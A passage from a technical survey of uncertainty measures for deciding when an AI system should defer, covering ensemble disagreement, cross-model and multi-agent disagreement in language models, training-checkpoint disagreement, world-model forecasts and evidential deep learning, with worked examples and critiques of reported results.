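A second objection is that mutual information changes when all the forecasts move together. Lowering each of the five forecasts in case C by 0.3 leaves them exactly as far apart as before, but mutual information falls from 0.113 to 0.059 bits. (The paper's own example compares two ranges of width 0.4 and gives 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The second figure should be 0.043, so the effect there is much smaller than it appears.)

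Because entropy is a concave function, spreading forecasts out around an unchanged average always lowers the average member entropy and therefore raises mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information can fall in this case, which is a mistake. Their example compares two distributions with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5.

Their last objection is to calculating aleatoric uncertainty by subtracting epistemic uncertainty from total uncertainty. Before any learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, the difference must then be zero, even for a process that is pure chance. They conclude that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

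*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* offers a replacement based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble is its distance from the nearest state in which all members give the same forecast q:

Wasserstein spread = ½ · min over q of (1/M) Σₘ Σ_y |pₘ(y) − q(y)|

For a yes-or-no outcome, the best q is the median forecast, so the measure is the members' average distance from their median. In case B, the median is 0.97 and the distances are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.87, which average 0.182.

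| Forecasts | Mutual information (bits) | Member variance | Wasserstein spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | 0.496 | 0.123 | 0.182 |
| Case C (0.6 to 1.0) | 0.113 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| Case C lowered by 0.3 | 0.059 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| Every probability equally plausible | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Both the new measure and member variance stay the same when the forecasts shift together. The new measure doesn't give complete ignorance the highest score either, because *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* drops that requirement for epistemic uncertainty. It is also less sensitive than mutual information in one respect. If the median is 0.8, replacing two forecasts of 0.9 with 0.85 and 0.95 raises mutual information but leaves the new measure unchanged.

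A more serious drawback for deferral is that the Wasserstein spread is not the expected regret of any decision about the outcome, so it doesn't estimate how much a helper could reduce losses. The argument for it relies on proofs and includes no test on deferral. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) has since used a version with squared distances to measure uncertainty about the future-reward forecasts of a system that learns to run a power grid.

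### Which outcomes the members disagree about

All of these measures give one number per case. The number can be the same whether the members disagree about two harmless outcomes or about a harmless one and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens divide mutual information among the possible outcomes instead. Let μₖ be the average probability that the members give to outcome k, and σₖ² the variance of those probabilities. The share of outcome k is

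Cₖ = σₖ² / (2μₖ)

The formula comes from approximating each member's entropy by a second-order Taylor expansion around the average forecast. The first-order terms cancel when averaged over the members, because the members' deviations from their average sum to zero. The second derivative of entropy with respect to the probability of outcome k is −1/pₖ, and the mixed second derivatives are zero. The average member entropy is therefore roughly the total entropy minus the sum of σₖ²/(2μₖ). Subtracting it from the total entropy leaves the sum of the Cₖ, which approximates mutual information in nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits).

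Dividing by μₖ matters for rare outcomes. The variance can't exceed μₖ(1 − μₖ), so if an outcome has an average probability of 0.01, its variance is at most 0.0099, however sharply the members disagree. But Cₖ can still reach 0.495 for that outcome.

Toure and Stephens tested the measure on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections and sorted them into four grades, treating the lower two as safe and the upper two as critical. A Bayesian network made thirty predictions for each of 7,948 test images, and its grade was right 80 percent of the time. The network then deferred the images that scored highest on the measure. Among the critical images it kept, the share it had graded as safe is the miss rate. The table gives the area under the miss rate curve over all levels of coverage, and the miss rate at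 80 percent coverage.

| Signal for deferral | Area under the curve | Miss rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Cₖ among the critical grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |
| Sum of Cₖ over the critical grades | 0.327 | 0.321 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Member variance, all grades | 0.457 | 0.341 |
| Total entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| One minus the top probability | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Member variance, critical grades only | 0.650 | 0.409 |

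The best per-grade score cut the area by 34.7 percent compared with mutual information. At 80 percent coverage the gain was smaller, and the network still missed 30 percent of the critical images it did not defer. The raw variance of the critical grades did worse than total entropy, so focusing on those grades was not enough by itself. The highest grade had an average probability of only about 0.06, so its variance was always small.

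The ten signals tested did not include an important baseline, the average probability of the critical grades. Chow's rule uses this probability when missing a critical case is the more serious mistake, because it determines the expected loss of calling an eye safe. Without that baseline, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from measuring disagreement and how much from giving more weight to the critical grades.

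The ranking of the scores also changed with the source of disagreement. With dropout, the largest critical Cₖ got 0.419, hardly better than mutual information at 0.425. The best result, 0.197, came from a score that counts a safe and a critical grade together only if the probability of one tends to rise when the other falls. The same score got 0.223 with a five-member ensemble, but 0.416 with the original network. An operator would need labelled cases from the actual system to choose between the scores.

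The breakdown shows differences that are not visible in a single number. Average mutual information was similar when the network graded the most severe eyes as healthy (0.024 nats) and when it made the much less dangerous error of grading them one level too low (0.027 nats). The Cₖ, however, differed clearly between the two errors.

Looking only at the dangerous outcome can work less well, however, when the cases are unfamiliar. Toure and Stephens tested whether the scores from another network, which predicted deaths in intensive care, could pick out newborns, whom it had not seen in training. The sum of the Cₖ for death and survival had an AUROC of 0.815, and mutual information had 0.802. The Cₖ for death alone had 0.740, because most of the extra disagreement concerned survival.

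### Disagreement between language models

A common way to detect uncertainty in a language model, called self-consistency, is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement with other models can reveal such errors. It used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included question answering, mathematics, translation and summarization.

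Hamidieh and colleagues measure disagreement as the average similarity among a model's own answers minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the other models' answers. Self-consistency gives an uncertainty of 0.05, while disagreement is 0.55. Hamidieh and colleagues add the two to get a total uncertainty of 0.60.

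Among the 5 percent of answers with the highest self-consistency, the other models disagreed significantly more with wrong answers than with right ones. The gap shrank as self-consistency fell, so disagreement was most useful where self-consistency, the usual signal, did not indicate an error.

The comparison used ten answers in each case, either all from one model or two from each of the five models. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-consistency on every task, with gains of 0.13 to 0.15 on the three tasks where it gained most. The method also helped two larger commercial models on factual questions, raising AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

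Disagreement alone did much worse than the total. On seven of the ten tasks, its area under the risk-coverage curve was larger (worse) than that of self-consistency. On trivia questions, the area was 0.343 for disagreement, 0.254 for self-consistency and 0.208 for the total. The total measures how much a model's answers differ from those of the other models, so it resembles the total entropy of an ensemble more than mutual information. The experiment is therefore good evidence for consulting other models, but not for deferring on the basis of epistemic uncertainty alone.

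Disagreement detected errors best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. On such tasks, they agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. Disagreement worked badly for summaries, because two good summaries can differ widely.

The five models are more independent than copies of one network, but they have similar architectures and probably learned from overlapping text. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is too low when models share data or biases. The gain was small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but it could also be because all five models had learned the same misconceptions.

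### Agents with different roles

Giving one model several roles takes fewer resources than using several separate models. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) uses five agents that are all the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions, such as to act as a devil's advocate or a systematic verifier. Each agent answers alone, and the majority decides. The vote share, the obvious signal, doesn't distinguish a three-to-two vote in which the minority has a strong argument from one in which its argument is poor.

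DiscoUQ also uses the arguments behind the votes. When the vote is split, the model rereads all five answers and scores how much the two sides rely on the same evidence, how strong the minority's case is and whether it adds anything new, how certain the majority sounds, and how complex the reasoning is. It also notes the stage at which they diverge. A logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, turns these scores and the vote share into a probability that the majority is right.

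Over 2,750 questions from four benchmarks, DiscoUQ had an average AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.770 for vote share and 0.769 for the entropy of the votes. A stronger baseline, in which the model read all five answers and gave its own answer and confidence, had 0.791. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, DiscoUQ scored 0.766, lower than both vote share (0.796) and the stronger baseline (0.868).

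The choice of baseline matters even more for deferral. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, DiscoUQ could keep 65.6 percent of cases at 95 percent accuracy, compared with 40.4 percent for vote share. The single call that reread the answers could keep 91.2 percent, partly because it could overrule the majority.

The five agents share every weight, so anything false the model has learned can affect all of them, and their disagreement mostly shows how sensitive the answer is to the role. Jiang also replaced two of the five with a smaller model from another developer, Llama-3.1-8B. Disagreement became rarer but more informative. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of plain vote share rose from 0.798 to 0.881, slightly above the 0.867 that DiscoUQ had reached with five copies of one model. The comparison is rough because the two groups of agents made different mistakes, but on that benchmark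 adding a different model helped about as much as DiscoUQ's analysis of the agents' arguments. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the AUROC of vote share rose only from 0.647 to 0.675.

In content moderation, the members of an ensemble may disagree even when none of them lacks knowledge. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) made five agents from one model by giving each a different perspective, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or following the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and explained why. The method compares both the decisions and the explanations. If the agents give similar reasons but reach different conclusions, the comment is a prime candidate for human review, because the dispute may be about values.

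On 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection, this signal predicted which ones human annotators would disagree about most, with an AUROC of 0.72. The entropy of the agents' votes reached 0.66, and a classifier trained on 200 labelled comments reached 0.73. The signal also did better than a measure of how much the agents' explanations differed, but not when all five agents had the same prompt. As with DiscoUQ, the agents all use the same model, so they share its blind spots.

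The study measured human disagreement rather than error, so it doesn't show that escalation would prevent wrong decisions. Average human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 where at least four agents agreed and gave similar reasons, and 0.34 where they agreed for different reasons. This doesn't fit the theory well, because the first group should be the safest to automate. That group had just 41 comments, but the result suggests that similar explanations may be a sign of contested comments even when the agents agree.

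In a debate, the agents also see each other's answers. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, had five different models discuss each question for five rounds before a majority vote. Part of their uncertainty score is the share of agents whose removal would change the result. No single removal can change a four-to-one vote, but removing one of the majority in a three-to-two vote leaves a tie, and the result then depends on how the system breaks ties. This share therefore adds no information to the final vote counts.

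The full score averages it with the entropy of the answers and a check for any remaining dissent. On school mathematics problems, the average score was 0.67 when the group was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. But Tang and colleagues don't compare the score with vote share or entropy alone, or test the removal check separately, so it is unknown how much the score improves on a simple count of votes.

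The models come from different developers and answer independently at first, but by the last round each has read the others' arguments. Their final agreement may therefore reflect persuasion as well as separate evidence. Wawer and Chudziak cite a 2024 study by Estornell and Liu in which debating agents with shared training data converged on shared misconceptions.

Tang and colleagues then trained the agents with rewards for correct answers, for agreeing with each other and for not changing their minds. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 68.4 to 92.3 percent, and the average uncertainty score fell from 0.285 to 0.058. But the training may make disagreement a weaker signal, because agents rewarded for agreeing can also agree on the remaining errors. Anyone who uses disagreement to decide when to defer would have to measure again, after such training, how often a unanimous group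 is wrong.

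## How disagreement changes during training and over a forecast

The ensembles discussed so far consisted of finished models that answered at a single moment. Disagreement also changes over time, in two unrelated ways. A network's label for an input can change during training, so copies of the network saved at different points can disagree. When an ensemble forecasts many steps ahead, its members' predictions can diverge or converge with each step.

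### Label changes during training

Engineers usually save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues proposed using these checkpoints to decide which inputs to reject in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2022). Their method needs no extra training and works on any network whose checkpoints still exist. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes a version with five steps.

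1. Run the input through all T checkpoints and record each one's label. The last checkpoint is the finished network, and its label is the system's answer.
2. Set aₜ to 1 if checkpoint t gives a different label from the last one, and to 0 if it gives the same label.
3. Give checkpoint t the weight (t/T)ᵏ, so that late disagreements count for more.
4. Add up the weighted disagreements: g(x) = Σₜ (t/T)ᵏ · aₜ.
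5. Answer if g(x) is at or below a threshold, and reject the input if it is above.

Suppose there are ten checkpoints, k is 2, and the finished network labels two photographs "cat" with a probability of 0.9 each. On the first photograph, checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 gave "dog" and the rest gave "cat", so the score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. On the second, only checkpoints 7, 8 and 9 gave "dog", so the score is 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.94. With a threshold of 1, the system answers on the first photograph and rejects the second. The final probability and the number of disagreements are the same for both photographs, so neither could separate them.

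Late disagreements count for more because they are rare on training examples. Rabanser and colleagues formalize this with Chebyshev's inequality. Let eₜ be the share of training examples on which checkpoint t disagrees with the finished network. The variance of aₜ over those examples is eₜ(1 − eₜ), and the inequality limits the chance that a training example disagrees at checkpoint t to

eₜ(1 − eₜ) / (1 − eₜ)² = eₜ / (1 − eₜ)

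If 2 percent of training examples disagree, the limit is 2.04 percent. The exact chance that a training example disagrees is 2 percent by definition, so the inequality adds nothing. The lemma also presents the limit as the probability that the input belongs to the training set. That doesn't follow, because a pattern can be rare among training examples and even rarer among other inputs.

The method depends on a network continuing to change its label on inputs it will get wrong, and the experiments support this. During training, disagreement fell towards zero on correctly classified test images, much as it did on training images, but it stayed high for much longer on misclassified test images.

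The thesis compares accuracy at fixed coverage on four image collections. In the table, softmax confidence is the top probability from one fully trained network, and the ensemble's signal is the top probability after averaging the probabilities from ten separately trained networks. All methods have the same accuracy at full coverage.

| Images | Accuracy at full coverage | Softmax confidence, 80% coverage | Checkpoints, 80% | Ensemble, 80% | Ensemble with checkpoints, 80% |
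|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 92.9 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 75.1 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 81.1 | 87.1 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 77.6 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 89.7 |

The checkpoint score beat a single network's confidence on all four collections and roughly matched the ensemble, which takes ten times as much training. But it requires running each input through many checkpoints. Between 25 and 50 checkpoints gave good results, and ten were enough if the system kept at least 50 to 70 percent of its cases.

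Disagreement between checkpoints only matched the first-order signal from an ensemble of ten networks. A fair test of disagreement also needs a baseline that averages the probabilities of the same checkpoints, and this comparison lacks one.

The 2022 version, which used a weighted average instead of a sum, gave similar results with a different type of network. At 90 percent coverage on CIFAR-10, its error rate was 1.83 percent, compared with 2.78 percent for softmax confidence and 2.87 percent for dropout. A method that changes how the network trains reached 1.90 percent, so the 2022 version's main advantage over that method was convenience.

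It is also doubtful that the score measures second-order uncertainty. Rabanser argues that it responds to both noise and ignorance, and a toy example in the thesis shows the response to noise. A simple classifier is trained to separate two clouds of points, which the experimenter moves closer together until they coincide. Each point is then equally likely to have either label, so there is nothing left to learn. The finished classifier is still confident over large areas, but the checkpoint score is high there because the boundary kept jumping during training. The high score reflects first-order uncertainty that is missing from the classifier's own probabilities.

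The score fails completely when a network settles on the wrong label early and never changes it, because the score is then zero and the system answers. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this case and the opposite one, where the label never settles but the answer is right. According to the thesis, the checkpoints of one training run also cover only one region of the possible solutions, while separately trained networks can end up in different regions. In very large networks, the late checkpoints may be almost identical, which leaves little disagreement to measure.

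Another chapter of the thesis tests the method under differential privacy, which adds noise to training so that a network reveals little about any one person's data. The checkpoint method was the most competitive there, particularly under strict privacy. Each extra ensemble member uses up more of the permitted privacy loss, whereas checkpoints come from a single run. All these results come from one group at the University of Toronto, so replication by other groups would be more useful than testing on another benchmark.

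### Forecasts that run many steps ahead

A world model is a network that predicts the effects of an agent's actions. A robot can use one to simulate a sequence of actions before carrying out any of them. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate. Developers often use ensemble disagreement as a warning, and penalize uncertain forecasts, cut them short or veto the actions that lead to them.

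*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested whether this warning tracks physical error. It used DINO-WM, a world model, on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. An image network with fixed weights converts each camera frame into numerical features. A second network, the predictor, receives the features of the last three frames, the actions, and the pusher's position and velocity, and predicts the features of the next frame. The predictor must infer the block's position and movement from the images alone.

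Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors of the same design on resampled data and measured the spread of their predictions. They also trained a readout that converts features into the block's position, so they could express errors in pixels. The simulator's picture is 512 pixels wide and the block is 120 pixels across.

For predictions one step ahead under familiar conditions, disagreement was a fairly good guide to physical error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56, and disagreement identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Some of this relationship arose because both disagreement and error rise when the block moves further, but a correlation of 0.41 remained among predictions with equal movement.

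When the predictors ran on their own output, as they do when a robot plans, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Disagreement kept growing through all 50 steps, but it became a poor guide to which forecasts were wrong.

Pooling all the steps can hide this decline. Error and disagreement both grow as a forecast gets longer, so they correlate even if disagreement contains no information about individual cases. In the pooled data, the step number alone ranked physical error as well as disagreement did. A system that cut off its forecasts at a fixed level of disagreement might therefore gain little over one that always stopped after the same number of steps.

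### When the physics changes

A robot most needs a warning when the world no longer behaves as it did in training. Khan and Šiljak simulated this with 200 pairs of runs. In each pair, the runs were identical until the physics changed in one of them. The predictors looked one step ahead and received real frames throughout, because a forecast made without new frames could not register a later change. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run. The observed prediction error is the distance between the predicted features and the features of the frame that arrived.

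| Change | Physical error | Observed prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction rises from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Unseen shove moves the block 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

The shove could not affect disagreement at first, because the predictors had not yet received a frame that showed it. Two steps later, when they had received one, disagreement fell to 0.74 times its normal value. The largest rise, to 1.13 times its normal value, came from a change in lighting that did not alter the physics.

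An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of the runs with a slippery floor. A system that deferred on this signal would have asked for help less often when its errors had nearly tripled. The block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor, and more movement normally raises disagreement, so the block's movement can't explain the lower alarm rate.

Khan and Šiljak then tested whether the image features had lost the evidence or the predictors were not using it. A small classifier given the same three frames distinguished the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77, so the features contained at least some of the evidence, though they acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up other differences between the runs. They then replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible movement. On the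 slippery floor the block had typically travelled 46 pixels across those frames, yet removing the movement changed the prediction error by less than 3 percent. Substituting earlier frames from a different run raised the error by 6 to 65 percent. The predictors therefore used the content of the earlier frames but made little use of the block's movement between them.

The reason lies in the training data, where friction never varied and the block moved only while the pusher touched it. The current frame and the action almost determined what happened next, so the predictors could do well without learning to read the block's speed. When the floor became slippery, all three failed to allow for sliding. Because they all ignored the block's speed, it couldn't make their predictions differ.

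Training more copies of the same predictor would not solve this. Khan and Šiljak suggest predictors that infer the current physics from recent movement, but did not test any. They also expect that training with varied friction would fix this failure, but that the predictors would still miss changes in anything else the training data held constant.

The observed prediction error did respond because it measures how far the predictions are from the next frame. If all three predictors have the block stopping in the same place and the next frame shows it somewhere else, the error is large even though they agree.

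The experiment covers one simulated task and one kind of world model. The three predictors had only about 5 percent of the training steps of the published DINO-WM model, and disagreement normally shrinks with more training, so the alarm rates in particular could change. The published model also ignored the block's movement, so the explanation is more certain than the exact figures. The readout was imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels compared with a typical block error of 7.9, but correcting for this raised the effect of the slippery floor from 2.79 to 3.04.

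The simulator contained no randomness and the predictors gave single forecasts without probabilities, so Khan and Šiljak had no entropy to compare with disagreement. Their results are evidence against relying on a second-order signal when the physics changes, but they don't show that a first-order signal would have done better.

### Evidence from other world models

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different failure in recurrent world models, which keep a running summary of past steps. They trained these models on four simulated control tasks and measured how much five predictors disagreed over 50-step forecasts. Physical error grew steadily. In forecasts that began from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in forecasts from familiar states.

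They attribute this to the model's imagined states drifting towards regions that were common in training, where the predictors agree, even though the real system would have gone elsewhere. Those regions also tended to have high rewards, so the forecasts were too optimistic. An agent that relied on these forecasts could become more confident in a plan as the plan got worse.

Disagreement may have fallen partly because Berger and colleagues chose the states with the highest disagreement as the unfamiliar ones, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This can't explain why disagreement stayed low while the error grew in forecasts from familiar states, which they chose for low disagreement.

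Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their own model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps. So low disagreement can be misleading in one type of world model. In another type, disagreement rises as it should but is a weak indicator of which forecasts are wrong.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors that shared an image network with fixed weights, as Khan and Šiljak's did. The task was to control a simulated running animal. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error when the actions came from a controller trained for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. Here too, disagreement was informative close to the training conditions and almost useless far from them. The higher figure may overstate how useful disagreement is, because Vakalis measured feature error, and Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement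 ranks feature error much better than physical error.

An obvious fix is to add a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. Vakalis gave this distance and disagreement equal weight, which slightly improved the ranking for the original five predictors. The same formula made the ranking worse on two other types of world model, where the correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388. Disagreement alone was still informative on both, so it can be informative in some world models. Because of the failures above, though, an operator has to check it on the model and conditions in question.

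### Deferring on errors that have already occurred

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a robot safety filter around the observed prediction error. A safety filter defers by handing control to a cautious backup controller when the world model predicts that the planned action would lead to danger.

At each step, the filter measures the distance between the state the model predicted and the state it infers from the new camera image. It uses these errors to draw a sphere around the next predicted state, finds the least safe state inside the sphere, and hands over control if that state is too dangerous. The sphere is small while the model predicts well, so the filter rarely interferes. Large errors make the sphere grow, and the filter becomes more cautious.

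The radius is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors, up to a fixed maximum. The filter adjusts αₜ after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 if not. Cao and Bansal set the target α to 0.2 and the step size λ to 0.05. A miss therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the sphere, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

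In the first test, a simulated car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement within an ensemble stayed below its alarm level until the car hit an obstacle. The observed prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered it away in time.

The results were more mixed with robot arms. A real arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the researchers replayed failed runs to see which filters would have prevented the failure. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any alternative. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, a filter based on disagreement also did well, because the movement was unlike the training data. In a simulated task with disturbed conditions, the disagreement filter had the fewest accidents, but it intervened so often that the arm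 frequently stalled.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive. It needs at least one bad prediction before it becomes more cautious, although it starts with the largest permitted sphere while it has little data. A car still some distance from an obstacle has time to respond after a bad prediction, but an agent about to delete a folder may not, since its first observed error could be the loss of the files. Prediction error also doesn't distinguish gaps in the model's knowledge from randomness in the environment. If the environment is random, even a model with the true probabilities would often be wrong in its single best forecast, and the filter would become cautious anyway.

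## Evidential networks that predict their own lack of evidence

A single pass through an evidential network gives both a prediction and a measure of how much evidence supports it, whereas ensembles and checkpoints need several forecasts for each input. A system can then defer when that measure is low. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the best-known version.

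### Evidence and vacuity

An ordinary classifier converts its final scores into one probability per class. An evidential network converts each score into an amount of evidence, which can't be negative. If eₖ is the evidence for class k, the output is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

αₖ = eₖ + 1

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over class probabilities, and with two classes it is the same as a Beta distribution. Let K be the number of classes and S the sum of the parameters, called the total concentration. Then

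expected probability of class k = αₖ / S

vacuity = K / S

With no evidence, every parameter is 1, every combination of class probabilities is equally plausible, and vacuity is 1. As evidence grows, vacuity falls towards 0. Developers want vacuity to be low on inputs like the training data and high on unfamiliar ones, as *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains.

Suppose a network assesses two folders that an agent wants to delete. It gives (safe, harmful) parameters of (4, 1) for the first and (80, 20) for the second. The evidence works like a count of past cases.

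| | First folder | Second folder |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (4, 1) | (80, 20) |
| Evidence for "safe" and "harmful" | 3 and 0 | 79 and 19 |
| Expected probability of "safe" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation of that probability | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Vacuity | 0.4 | 0.02 |

A rule that defers when vacuity is above 0.1 sends the first folder to a reviewer and lets the agent decide on the second. A rule based on the expected probability can't distinguish the two folders.

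Vacuity comes from subjective logic, which *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes as a theory that extends probability with an explicit amount of "don't know". For the first folder, 0.6 of the belief goes to "safe", none to "harmful" and 0.4 to neither. Splitting the 0.4 equally between the two outcomes again gives "safe" an expected probability of 0.8.

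Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, not on how that evidence divides between the classes. Parameters of (4, 1) and (3, 2) both give a vacuity of 0.4. But if the Dirichlet distribution is correct and each mistake counts as 1, the expected regret is 0.0125 for (4, 1) and 0.0875 for (3, 2). A helper who knew the true probability would therefore be seven times as useful in the second case, so even a correct vacuity is only a rough guide to how much deferral can help.

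### The training loss

Sensoy and colleagues train the network on ordinary labelled examples. Let yₖ be 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, and let p̄ₖ be the expected probability of class k. The loss on one example is the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, which works out as

Σₖ [ (yₖ − p̄ₖ)² + p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (S + 1) ]

The first term is the error of the expected probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution.

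They add a regulariser, a penalty with weight λ. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the network's Dirichlet distribution differs from the flat one, whose parameters all equal 1. Before calculating it, they set the parameter of the correct class to 1, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. They also phase it in over the first ten passes through the training data, which lets the network start learning before the penalty takes full effect. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) describes another schedule, which raises the weight steadily until training ends.

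According to *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023), the penalty has the side effect of pushing examples towards zero evidence, where these networks have trouble learning. High vacuity may then come from a failure to learn, even if there were plenty of examples.

### Why outcomes can't teach the spread

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raised the central objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. A network can learn first-order probabilities because each label is a random draw from the true probabilities. To learn a Dirichlet distribution the same way, it would need draws from that distribution, each of which would be a whole set of class probabilities. Bengs and colleagues conclude that such data can't exist even in principle, because the true probabilities for a given input are fixed.

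Without such data, the result depends on the loss. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analysed the two usual designs. One averages the prediction before scoring it. Since (4, 1) and (80, 20) both average to 0.8, they receive the same loss for any outcome, and training does not favour either pair. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different random starting weights, the parameters varied widely between runs.

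Sensoy and colleagues use the other design, which scores each possible probability and then averages the scores. If the true probability of "safe" is 0.8, the first term of their loss averages 0.32 for both (4, 1) and (80, 20). The variance term adds 0.053 for (4, 1) but only 0.003 for (80, 20), and it would add even less for (8000, 2000). Without a penalty, the loss is therefore lowest when there is no spread.

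Bengs and colleagues prove this for any convex loss, such as squared error or logarithmic loss, and any number of examples. For example, after seven heads in ten coin tosses, the output that minimizes the loss is complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7. Jürgens and colleagues extend the result to networks that predict quantities and counts. In their experiment with this kind of loss, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

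A better loss may not solve this problem. For first-order forecasts, squared error and logarithmic loss are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a second-order equivalent in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* and concluded that there seems to be none.

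Suppose one forecaster's belief is (4, 1) and another's is (80, 20), as with the two folders. Both give "safe" a probability of 0.8. Because the loss depends only on the report and the outcome, any given report has the same expected loss for both forecasters. The same reports are therefore best for both, so no loss can make honest reporting the only best choice for each of them.

### How the penalty sets the spread

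A penalty prevents the spread from collapsing, but its weight, λ, then determines how wide the spread is. When the true probability is 0.8, the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues averages 0.13 for (4, 1) and 2.32 for (80, 20), before it is multiplied by λ. The squared error is 0.05 lower for (80, 20), so (4, 1) has the lower total loss if λ is above about 0.023 and (80, 20) does if λ is below that, regardless of the number of training examples.

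Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found the exact solution for a large family of these methods. They first showed that several losses with quite different justifications are mathematically equivalent. For logarithmic loss with a penalty on all the evidence, including evidence for the correct class, the best parameters are

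αₖ = 1 + pₖ / λ

where pₖ is the true probability of class k. For a folder whose true probability of being safe is 0.8, the formula gives these outputs:

| Penalty weight λ | Best parameters | Expected probability of "safe" | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.8, 1.2) | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | (9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| 0.01 | (81, 21) | 0.79 | 0.020 |

The class probabilities add up to 1, so the total concentration is K + 1/λ for every input. Such a network, if perfectly trained, would give every familiar input the same vacuity, so vacuity would be useless for choosing which of those inputs to defer. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. Vacuity does vary in practice, but the loss doesn't tie that variation to ignorance.

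Shen and colleagues also trained networks on increasing amounts of data. Accuracy on new images improved, but mutual information calculated from the Dirichlet distributions stayed almost constant. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, even though the noise in the data was the same.

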